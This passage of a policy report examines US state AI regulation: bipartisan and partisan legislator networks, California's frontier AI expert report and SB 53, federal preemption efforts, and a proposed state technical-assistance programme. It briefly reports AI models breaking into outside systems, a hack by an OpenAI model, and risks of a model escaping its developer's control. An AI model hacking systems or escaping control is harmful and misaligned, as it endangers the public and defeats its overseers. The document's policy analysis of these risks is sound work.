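States kept regulating AI without the group. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (June 2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the president had warned them not to. Several smaller or more cautious networks took over parts of the group's work.

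Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy opened the State AI Policy Forum on 26 September 2025. Its organiser, Kshirsagar, described legislators caught between industry lobbyists who warn against regulation and advocacy groups who warn about risks (*The State AI Policy Forum*, 2025). The forum would bring these perspectives together and focus on "understanding rather than advocacy". Legislators on a steering committee would guide the choice of topics, and a council of academics would advise. Pluribus News reported that the centre wanted to give legislators a "fresh start" (*State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges*).

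The forum has announced no plan for model bills, which makes it more careful than FPF's group in that respect. It is more closed in other ways. Legislators need an invitation, the Chatham House Rule applies again, and Kshirsagar's announcement named no members of the steering committee. Public accounts of the forum mostly date from its launch, so as of late 2026 it is unclear how many Republicans attend or whether anything learned there has affected a bill.

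Future Caucus, an organisation for young legislators, set up an AI task force of 12 lawmakers from both parties (Future Caucus, *Twelve Young Lawmakers Join Forces to Shape State AI Policy*). The National Conference of State Legislatures also has an AI task force, with Maroney as vice chair. It existed alongside the multistate group and shared several members with it.

Some Democrats have organised among themselves. In March 2026, Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* revealed a private chat called "Frontier AI Legislators" on the encrypted messaging service Signal. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, founded it in 2025. Its nine members came from New York, Massachusetts, Illinois, Colorado, Vermont, California and Rhode Island, and none were Republicans.

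The members exchange bill language and compare what lobbyists tell them. Bores said they had noticed lobbyists going from state to state and "sometimes saying different things to different people". Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative, found the chat a relief from the isolation of being one of very few people in a statehouse working on AI against very large companies. The chat also influenced New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Bores and his co-sponsor dropped a section on outside audits from the bill because they thought it had become too weak, and other members had worried that lobbyists would treat the weak version as the most any state should ask for.

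Bores, Priestley and a third member of the chat, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of California, had all signed the multistate group's open letter in 2024. This doesn't prove that they turned to a one-party network because the bipartisan one had stopped, and Priestley also belongs to Future Caucus's task force. But the chat is the only one of these networks known to have shaped a law on frontier AI. Its members get advice from like-minded colleagues rather than the analysis that technical assistance would provide, which both parties could check. Republican legislators working on the same risks have no obvious equivalent to the chat.

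Governors revived bipartisan cooperation on AI in autumn 2026. Sloan (2026), in *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*, reported on 1 October that Moore, Maryland's Democratic governor, would develop a framework for AI with Mike Braun, Indiana's Republican governor. They lead the National Governors Association, so their effort has the support of an established bipartisan body and doesn't depend on an outside think tank. The association published its principles in November. It wants federal rules for national risks, while states protect consumers, workers and children, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Humans must stay in control’*. Under that division, Washington would probably take on much of the responsibility for frontier AI.

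### How FPF's design differed from the justice model

FPF had no formal invitation like the letters that bring justice reinvestment providers to a state. It began convening the multistate group because several lawmakers asked it to, and membership was then open to any state legislator, official or staff member. This made it easy for the group to grow but left few people with a reason to defend it. FPF had no equivalent of the Republican leaders who had invited the CSG Justice Center to North Carolina. In Texas, the main Republican with a stake in the group was Capriglione, who was trying to save his own bill.

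The group also had no data comparable to a state's prison records. Members heard from experts and studied other states' laws, so supporters and critics both relied on figures from outside sources. Maroney cited a university study in which AI models were more likely to turn down Black mortgage applicants than white ones with identical finances. Ball answered with a newspaper survey that had found only eight false arrests from faulty facial recognition, and estimated the bills' compliance costs from a European study that predates ChatGPT. For Virginia, R Street quoted an industry association's figure of nearly $30 million in costs to developers. By contrast, North Carolina's fiscal staff had priced each part of their state's prison bill. Comparable data on how often Texas employers or lenders used AI, and with what results, would have made it harder to describe the Texas bill as an import from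 the European Union or Colorado.

Members of a justice reinvestment working group are publicly known. FPF promised confidentiality, understandably, since a legislator new to AI may want to ask basic questions without a lobbyist or primary opponent hearing them. But FPF could have published the list of members while keeping the discussions private. When critics accused it of steering legislators, the evidence that might have cleared it was confidential.

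Pew and FPF both had other activities that could call their neutrality into question. Pew had combined analysis with lobbying in Alaska. FPF took money from technology companies and federal agencies and published opinions on AI policy, while running a group meant to be independent of those funders and opinions. But Pew had a criminal justice team whose main purpose was helping states, whereas the multistate group was one of many FPF projects. Polonetsky gave it up to protect the others.

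## California's expert group on frontier AI and the law that followed

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, was the first US state law on the most severe risks of frontier AI. It adopted part of the advice in an expert report that Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, had requested a year earlier after vetoing a stricter bill. California's experts dealt with catastrophic risks, while the multistate group had mostly dealt with discrimination by AI systems.

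### The veto of SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September staff analysis, summarises what SB 1047 would have done. Developers would have had to adopt safety measures before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down completely, and hire an outside auditor. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have set auditing standards and updated the rules on which models were covered. The fine for a first violation could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or about $10 million for the smallest model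 covered.

The Assembly passed the bill 41 to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He wrote that California might have to act alone, but that its approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

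### The experts and their evidence

That same month Newsom asked three people for a report on governing the technology: Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Twenty scholars from their institutions helped. In March 2025 the group published a draft, which 24 outside experts reviewed, and invited public comments. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June.

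The group relied for its basic facts on an international scientific report by 96 experts rather than doing a large study of its own. That report separated risks with clear evidence of harm, such as scams and privacy violations, from those with growing but uncertain evidence, such as AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of human control.

The most recent evidence came from the AI companies. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic added stronger safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that one of its models passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Bommasani and colleagues noted that the evidence had grown since their March draft.

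Bommasani and colleagues also drew on the history of tobacco companies, which had suppressed research on the harm their products did, and energy companies, which had documented climate risks internally. They concluded that governments should use an industry's expertise but have independent experts check its claims, an approach they called "trust but verify". They added that AI companies might not share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. A few selected cases can illustrate this approach but can't show how well it would work for AI.

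The report therefore gave legislators principles but did not estimate how much any measure would reduce the risk. It did not argue for or against any bill. It recommended rules that would produce more evidence, because policymakers could choose the wrong measures if they act early, or act too late if they wait for evidence.

### From the report to SB 53

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a modest bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. An early Senate analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) lists no opponents. On 9 July, three weeks after the group's final report, Wiener expanded the bill into a disclosure measure based on the group's recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

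Wiener carried the bill for three advocacy groups, Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, and the experts did not draft its text. Economic Security California Action had also co-sponsored SB 1047. The Assembly's privacy committee then added more of the report's recommendations, including outside audits, according to its July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Further amendments in September removed several of these additions to address opponents' concerns.

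| Subject | Report, June 2025 | SB 53 after the July amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Developers should publish more about their safety practices and testing | Publish a detailed safety protocol and risk assessments, including for models used only inside the company | Publish a safety framework and summaries of assessments; send summaries on internal use to the state in confidence |
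| Incident reporting | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Developers report to the Attorney General within 15 days | Developers report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but fewer kinds of incident count |
| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting good-faith reports of risk even when the company has broken no law | Protects employees and contractors | Protects only employees who work on safety risks |
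| Third-party assessment | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | Yearly audits from 2030 | No audits; developers describe any outside assessment they use |
| Thresholds | Avoid general measures of company size, and make thresholds easy to change | 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in revenue; the Attorney General can change the definition | 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue; a state department recommends changes |

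The final law covers all five subjects, but the biggest loss was independent checking, the "verify" half of the group's formula. One September change instead broadened the law by lowering the threshold for a "catastrophic" risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. A risk of more than $1 billion in damage also qualifies. In either case, the harm must come from a single incident, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

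A large developer must explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then do what it has promised. The state sets no safety standard of its own. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

### Votes and positions

The Senate passed the early version 37 to 0 in May. In September the Assembly passed the final text 59 to 7, with 14 members not voting, and the Senate accepted it 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). These totals aren't broken down by party, but FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists four Republicans among the Assembly supporters: Diane Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Natasha Johnson and Kate Sanchez.

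Republicans held 10 of the 40 Senate seats, so at least seven Republicans must have voted for the bill in May. At least five of the eight senators who opposed the final version had supported the early one. The bill therefore had more bipartisan support before Wiener added the report's recommendations.

Anthropic was the only frontier developer among the registered supporters. It wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other leading companies already followed, and warned that without a law, companies might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. The bill would have required little change at Anthropic, so its support is weaker evidence that the rules were demanding.

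The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations asked for changes, quoting the experts' report, which had warned that thresholds based on company size could miss small developers with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek. They represented the report's advice accurately, but following it would have extended a bill they otherwise wanted to narrow. Legislators had added the revenue threshold to spare start-ups, and acknowledged in the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too.

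Other critics thought the law too weak. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology companies' lobbying had weakened it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) pointed out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state had no systematic way to check whether companies kept their promises and would have to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Newsom himself had said that the bill "does a little, not enough".

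### The first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers' safety frameworks and model reports are public, but their incident reports are confidential. The state does not have to publish anonymized summaries of incidents and whistleblower complaints until January 2027, so there is no official count yet of what companies have reported.

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* in September that SB 53 had not applied to a hack by OpenAI's AI, and that Wiener considered this a mistake. The late amendments may be part of the reason. Under the signed text, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. The July version also included financial or property damage.

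That month Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also convened a second expert group, with four members. One of them, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, had reviewed the first group's draft.

A state agency published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. Under them, the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development, and officials could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors. These are proposals, but Newsom has already signed two laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading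 AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), accused President Trump of letting "the fox" guard "the henhouse", so a Republican legislator would have had little reason to regard the advice that followed as neutral.

California's approach has spread to other Democratic-led states. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares SB 53 with similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's legislature passed its bill before California acted, so SB 53 could have influenced only the later changes to that bill.

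### How the group differed from a justice reinvestment working group

North Carolina's legislators helped run their state's prison review and then sponsored the resulting bill. No legislator belonged to the California group, and only the governor had asked for its advice. Legislators received a finished report, and their committee staff worked out how it applied to California's bill. When the heavily amended text came back to committee in September, the chair allowed two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each, according to a CalMatters transcript (2025).

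Democrats held the governorship and large majorities in both chambers, so they did not need Republicans to agree on the facts or the policy. This made it easier to pass a law but left no Republican leader with a stake in the project.

The group also had no state data to work from, because AI companies hold most of the evidence about their models. In justice reinvestment, an analyst could check a sheriff's complaint against court files and the state's own prison records, but Bommasani and colleagues had to rely heavily on what the companies chose to publish. SB 53 should supply some of the missing records, though legislators will normally see only summaries of the incident reports.

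Justice reinvestment providers often stayed for two or three years to help agencies carry out a new law. The California group had no such second phase. The closest equivalent is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice that Cuéllar and Scott Singer published with 11 co-writers in November 2026. Singer was one of the first report's two lead writers. The guide covers questions such as how much detail companies' frameworks should contain and how officials should sort incident reports. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives those reports.

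The guide also discloses that Cuéllar now works for Anthropic, the only frontier developer that registered support for SB 53. He moved there after the 2025 report, and the move is not evidence that Anthropic influenced it, but it gives sceptics a reason to ask whether the company did. The University of California, Chayes's employer, also supported the bill and stood to host CalCompute if the state built it. However, the group did not introduce CalCompute, which had been in Wiener's bills since 2024. Most published criticism was about lobbying over the bill rather than the experts. The report addressed doubts about the group's independence by stating that contributors acted in their own capacity and did not speak for their institutions.

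### Whether the report changed minds

The legislature had a majority for regulating frontier AI before the report. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, a much stricter bill than SB 53, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 won more votes in the Assembly, but it required far less of companies, so the larger vote doesn't show that the report persuaded anyone.

The report probably mattered most to Newsom and Wiener. Newsom had asked for a basis in evidence, and experts he had chosen supplied it, so Wiener could write a bill that Newsom would find hard to reject. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener's expansion of SB 53. Anthropic's letter cited the group in support of disclosure rules and contrasted them with SB 1047's technical requirements.

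It is less clear that Newsom changed his views. He had already accepted in his veto message that the danger was real and that the state should require safety protocols. His main objection was to regulating only the largest models, yet SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and put most of its duties on the richest companies. The lighter duties therefore seem to have mattered more to him than the report's advice on thresholds. The governor and the legislature already wanted some kind of law, and the report gave them a version they could both accept.

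Newsom moved towards stricter rules in 2026, after AI models had broken into outside systems. California's first expert group had recommended independent assessment 15 months earlier, but legislators had removed the audit requirement from SB 53 before he signed it.

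## What a state AI assistance programme would need

California's experts advised one governor, whose party also controlled the legislature. A programme built on the justice reinvestment model would have to win over leaders of both parties, often in states with much smaller staffs. States already have the records and the legal power to study some AI risks, especially cyberattacks on their own agencies. They have far less of either for studying the dangers specific to frontier AI, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

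### The records a state can get

North Carolina's leaders could tell the prison department and the courts to hand over individual case records. Frontier AI developers hold the results of their internal tests, the logs of what their models do and most of the evidence about accidents, and no governor has the power to make them hand these over.

Federal agencies hold some evidence too, and in 2026 they shared less of it. In June the Trump administration reportedly told a Commerce Department body, which evaluates advanced AI, to stop publishing reports on what the leading models can do (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The White House then finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release, but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework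 is done*).

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. On 30 October the government told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them:

- the seven-page framework itself
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government cites as the record covering the framework's legal authority
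- 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release

The government cited national security, confidential business information and privileged advice. It did not disclose in its letter which companies take part in the framework, which models it covers or what it requires. A state's analysts therefore can't find out whether federal officials have tested a particular model or what they found.

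They would have to start with records that the state controls or that anyone can read.

| Source | What analysts could learn | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The state's own use of AI | Which agencies use which systems, for what decisions and at what cost | Vendors may refuse to share error rates |
| Incident reports | What goes wrong and how quickly anyone notices | Companies' reports under California's SB 53 are confidential, and public summaries start only in 2027 |
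| Cyberattacks on public bodies | How often attackers succeed, how long recovery takes and what it costs | Officials often can't tell whether the attackers used AI |
| Published model evaluations | How well models do on set tasks, including hacking | Results go out of date within months |

Even records about a state's own use of AI can be hard to get. *AI in Criminal Justice*, a Stanford Law School study (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026), reports that police in King County, Washington, wanted to use Draft One, a tool from the body-camera company Axon that writes police reports from recordings. Dan Clark, a prosecutor there, asked how often the tool made things up, and Axon refused to share the data. He decided not to accept AI-written reports, which frustrated many of the county's 39 police agencies. A state could avoid this problem by making test results a condition of its contracts,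 though a small agency has little bargaining power on its own.

Records of cyberattacks are the closest equivalent to prison files. Public bodies already hold them, they include costs, and a legislature can order agencies to produce them.

### A reason for both parties to act

A prison forecast gave legislators an official number and showed them a cost they would soon have to pay, which they could reduce by changing their own laws. Nothing about frontier AI gives them all three yet.

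Protecting state power is one cause that both parties share. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. But legislators who agree that their state should keep its power over AI may disagree completely about how to use it.

Secrecy is another shared grievance. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to publish its testing framework. This suggests that a request for better information could attract both parties. However, the organisations were not legislators, and asking Washington for a document requires nothing of a state.

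A serious accident would give both parties a reason to act at once, but that reason might not last any longer than Louisiana's budget crisis did. An accident would also leave little time for analysis.

The cost of cyberattacks is probably the best substitute for prison budgets. Counties, schools and hospitals pay it whichever party runs them, and more capable AI could increase it. But it is much less regular than the cost of prisons. A state might go years without a major attack and then lose more in a month than in the previous decade, so a forecast of average losses would persuade fewer people than North Carolina's forecast of prison beds.

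### What Washington has left to the states

Advice on AI laws is of little use to a state that is not allowed to pass them. Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have pushed for preemption, federal action that overrides or blocks state law. Republican lawmakers tried again in November 2025, after the Senate vote, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Congress still had not passed a ban on state AI laws when President Trump signed an executive order on the subject on 11 December 2025.

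A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so this order relied on lawsuits and federal funding. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband funds. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes what followed. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to override state law.

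None of these steps is a statute, so state AI laws stand unless a court blocks them. But the pressure may have had some effect. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's law, and in May the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled. The lawsuits may not have been the main reason, because Governor Polis had had reservations about the law since signing it in 2024.

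In June two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also proposed a draft bill that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require independent audits, incident reports and risk-management plans, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

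The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas include much of SB 53 and the audits that California's legislators removed from it. Broadband Breakfast lists what states could still do under the bill:

- apply general laws that are not specifically about AI
- regulate the businesses and people who use AI
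- protect minors
- set conditions for what the state itself buys

In November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", which would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. That improves the prospects for floor preemption, although President Trump could veto it.

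For now, a state can regulate frontier developers if it accepts the risk of being sued and losing federal money. An assistance programme would be safer starting with state purchasing, agencies' own use of AI and emergency planning, the areas Congress is least likely to take away from states. If Congress passed floor preemption, which would let states keep rules that are "more protective" than the federal ones, someone would have to decide whether a state's rules qualified, and careful analysis from the state could help settle the dispute.

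### Keeping up with the models

Justice reinvestment working groups ran for 8 to 24 months. North Carolina's forecasts changed a good deal during that time, but the main finding, about probation, did not. A finding about what AI models can do might be out of date by the end of a process that long.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate:

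growth in time horizon = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold over a 12-month engagement (2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10), almost fivefold over 8 months, and about a hundredfold over 24 months.

The doubling rate seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger's reanalysis of the data (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, which implies growth of between 8 and 13 times a year. The horizons were less certain, and one plausible kind of error would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

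The trend is harder to interpret outside the tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's chart with data on the work AI does inside OpenAI and Google. The projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam was criticising projections rather than METR's own measurements, and used tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time instead of half. Still, analysts should not tell a legislature that a model with a 20-hour horizon can do any 20-hour job.

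If a working group starts in January with a list of what models can't do, some of the list will probably be wrong by the time a bill reaches the floor, whoever is right about the size of the gains. Analysts could update the list every three months and keep it out of the bill.

Other findings would last longer, such as whether a county has working backups, who must report an incident, and which official can order an agency to stop using an AI system. These things take years to change, and laws about them would still make sense after the models improved.

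### Who could supply and pay for the analysts

Universities have the most technical knowledge outside the AI companies. But the companies fund academic research and hire academics, so a sceptic could question an academic's independence, citing moves such as Cuéllar's to Anthropic. The 2021 survey suggested that Republican legislators may also be a little warier of academics. Legislators might be less suspicious of a public university in their own state than of a distant private one.

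The National Conference of State Legislatures serves legislators and their staff from both parties and already has an AI task force. But it also represents the states in Washington and opposes preemption, so an ally of the White House could see it as taking a side in the dispute. It also has reason to avoid recommending a bill that divides its members.

The Council of State Governments has the most relevant experience. Staff at its Justice Center know how to negotiate access to records and run a working group. But they have no comparable experience with frontier AI, and their justice work depends partly on federal grants that the White House wants to end.

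The best arrangement is probably for the Council to run the process, a state university to supply the technical specialists, and the legislature's own fiscal staff to make the official estimates. Nobody has tested whether both parties would accept this team on AI.

Finding the money would be at least as hard. Federal grants paid for much of justice reinvestment, but this administration is suing over a state AI law and is unlikely to pay for help writing more. AI companies could gain influence over advice about their own industry if they funded the programme, and critics attacked FPF partly over its funding before it left the multistate group. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded both justice reinvestment and work on AI risk, so critics could fairly ask whether it wanted a particular answer.

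Several funders with different views would be safer than one. They could publish the contract and agree not to pay for lobbying on the same subject in that state, which would avoid the trouble Pew had in Alaska. The state could also pay a small share, so that its legislators would have voted for the project and would find it harder to dismiss as something outsiders had brought in.

### Four kinds of permanent body

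Technical assistance ends after a few years, but AI will keep changing. Astrachan and colleagues, students at Stanford Law School, compared four kinds of public body that could oversee AI in criminal justice. They judged each on ease of setup, expertise, openness, stability, influence on policy and speed of response.

| Model | Examples | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal advisory committee | National Commission on Forensic Science | Quick to create, open to the public | Advice is not binding, and a new government may end it |
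| Legislative agency | Government Accountability Office; Office of Technology Assessment, closed in 1995 | Deep analysis, professional staff | Slow, and far from daily practice |
| Sentencing commission | US Sentencing Commission; state commissions in North Carolina and Minnesota | Mixes officials with permanent researchers, and revises its advice as results come in | Harder to create, with a narrow remit |
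| Congressional committee | Judiciary committees; Joint Committee on Taxation | Can hold hearings and write bills | Priorities change with its leaders; few have deep technical staff |

No model did well on all six criteria, but sentencing commissions came closest to a balance. Astrachan and colleagues recommended permanent bodies that pair decision-makers from different backgrounds with their own technical staff. They argued that such a body doesn't need binding powers if agencies must reply to its findings, or if funding and purchasing rules depend on them. These judgments rest on the history of existing institutions because no AI body of this kind has yet run long enough for anyone to measure its results.

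The study covers AI used by police and courts, not frontier developers, but the recommendation fits what happened in North Carolina. The Sentencing Commission there supplied the forecast before the assistance began and was still reporting on the law 15 years later. Alaska's new commission, by contrast, had to rely on Pew. Temporary assistance on AI would therefore be more useful if it left a small permanent team behind.

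Few states could afford a full technical staff. Jonathan Wroblewski, who taught the Stanford course, suggested that a group of states could house a shared technical body. In an article also called *AI in Criminal Justice*, he wrote that it could test AI tools, coordinate incident reports and give technical assistance to agencies without experts (Wroblewski, 2026). Sharing the cost makes sense, but the member states would have to agree on who runs the body, and its staff would be outsiders in most of those states.

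### An illustration: one state, nine months

The following design is an illustration, and no state has adopted it. It is for a hypothetical state of about ten million people, with a governor from one party and a legislature controlled by the other.

| Part | Design |
|---|---|
| Request | The governor, the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, the state auditor and the chief information officer sign a public letter. A joint committee then votes to ask for help in writing. |
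| Question | What could AI-assisted cyberattacks cost the state's public bodies over the next five years, and which measures would reduce that cost most? |
| Data | Five years of attack, insurance and recovery records from agencies, counties, schools and public hospitals; a list of the AI systems that agencies use; published tests of models' hacking ability |
| Working group | Sixteen named members: four legislators from each party, plus officials from agencies, counties, schools, a hospital and a utility |
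| Staff | Two data analysts, a security engineer, an AI evaluation specialist, a policy lead and a project manager |
| Time | Nine months to recommendations, timed to finish before the legislative session, then two years of help from two staff |
| Cost | $2.0 million to $2.6 million |

The committee's vote matters because, as with justice reinvestment, US tax law treats advice differently when a legislative body requests it. The members' names would be public from the start, unlike the names of most members of the multistate group.

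The analysis could start from a simple formula, much like the one for prison beds:

yearly cost = successful attacks per year × average cost of an attack

Suppose the records show 40 successful attacks a year at an average cost of $750,000 each, or $30 million in total. If AI doubled the number of attacks and defences stayed the same, the total would rise to $60 million. If better backups then cut the average cost to $500,000, the 80 attacks would cost $40 million. The state would have averted $20 million a year in costs but would still pay $10 million more than today. The analysts would need to explain the difference between averting an increase and reducing current costs before the vote, since justice reinvestment's supporters often failed to make it clear.

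Nobody knows how much AI will increase the number of attacks, so a single baseline would be misleading. The legislature's fiscal staff could publish three baselines, in which the number of attacks stays level, doubles or quadruples. A measure that paid for itself in all three would be easier for a sceptic to support.

The team would also run an exercise in which an AI developer warns the state that it has lost control of a model. Officials would find out who would take the call, whom they would consult and what they have the power to do. The exercise would need no data from the companies, and it would introduce legislators to a frontier risk without asking them to agree on how likely it is.

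The cost estimate assumes that each staff member costs $200,000 to $250,000 a year. Six people for nine months would cost about $0.9 million to $1.1 million. Travel, legal work, secure data storage and an outside review might add $0.3 million to $0.5 million, and the two years of follow-up another $0.8 million to $1 million. The total is between Open Philanthropy's 2014 estimate of $925,000 per state and the $6 million reached by counting everything Pew and the federal government spent. If the security engineer and the AI specialist cost twice as much as the others, the first nine months would cost $0.3 million to $0.4 million more.

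The funders and the state should agree in advance on what would count as failure, for example:

- Leaders of only one party have signed the letter after two months.
- Fewer than half of the counties and school districts have handed over records after four months.
- The legislature's fiscal staff decline to use the analysis in their own estimates.
- The final recommendations contain only what the state's technology department had already asked for.
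- Most legislators from one party vote against the resulting bill.
- Two years later, the state can't say whether its public bodies recover from attacks any faster.

If more states applied than the programme could help, the funders could choose among them by lottery. This would provide the fair comparison group that justice reinvestment never had, although with only a handful of states, the comparison could detect only a large effect.

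### The case that it would not work

A critic could say that this is a cybersecurity programme labelled as an AI programme. It meets the conditions for data, motive and authority because it covers a risk that states already manage, and a consultant could do much the same work. States have no records or budget lines for the dangers specific to frontier AI, and Congress may soon bar them from setting most rules for developers. After nine months, legislators might trust the analysts' advice on backups but be no closer to agreeing about biological weapons.

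States may also fail to act for reasons other than a lack of expertise. California's legislature passed SB 1047 without an expert report, and only a veto stopped it. In Alaska, the small commercial bail industry helped turn opinion against a reform that local officials had endorsed unanimously. AI companies have far more money, employ many of the people who understand the technology best, and could hire their own experts to dispute each finding.

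The critic could add that justice reinvestment is weak evidence that this kind of assistance works. It had detailed records, willing leaders and a cost that both parties wanted to cut, yet after more than a decade nobody had shown that it reduced prison populations nationally. An AI programme would apply the same method in harder conditions.

These objections are strong, and the one about the choice of subject is the hardest to answer. A trial in two or three states could show fairly cheaply whether legislators from both parties will ask for help on AI and use it. But the programme would matter for frontier AI only if legislators still trusted the analysts when a bill placed duties on developers, and a trial about cyberattacks on county offices would not test that.
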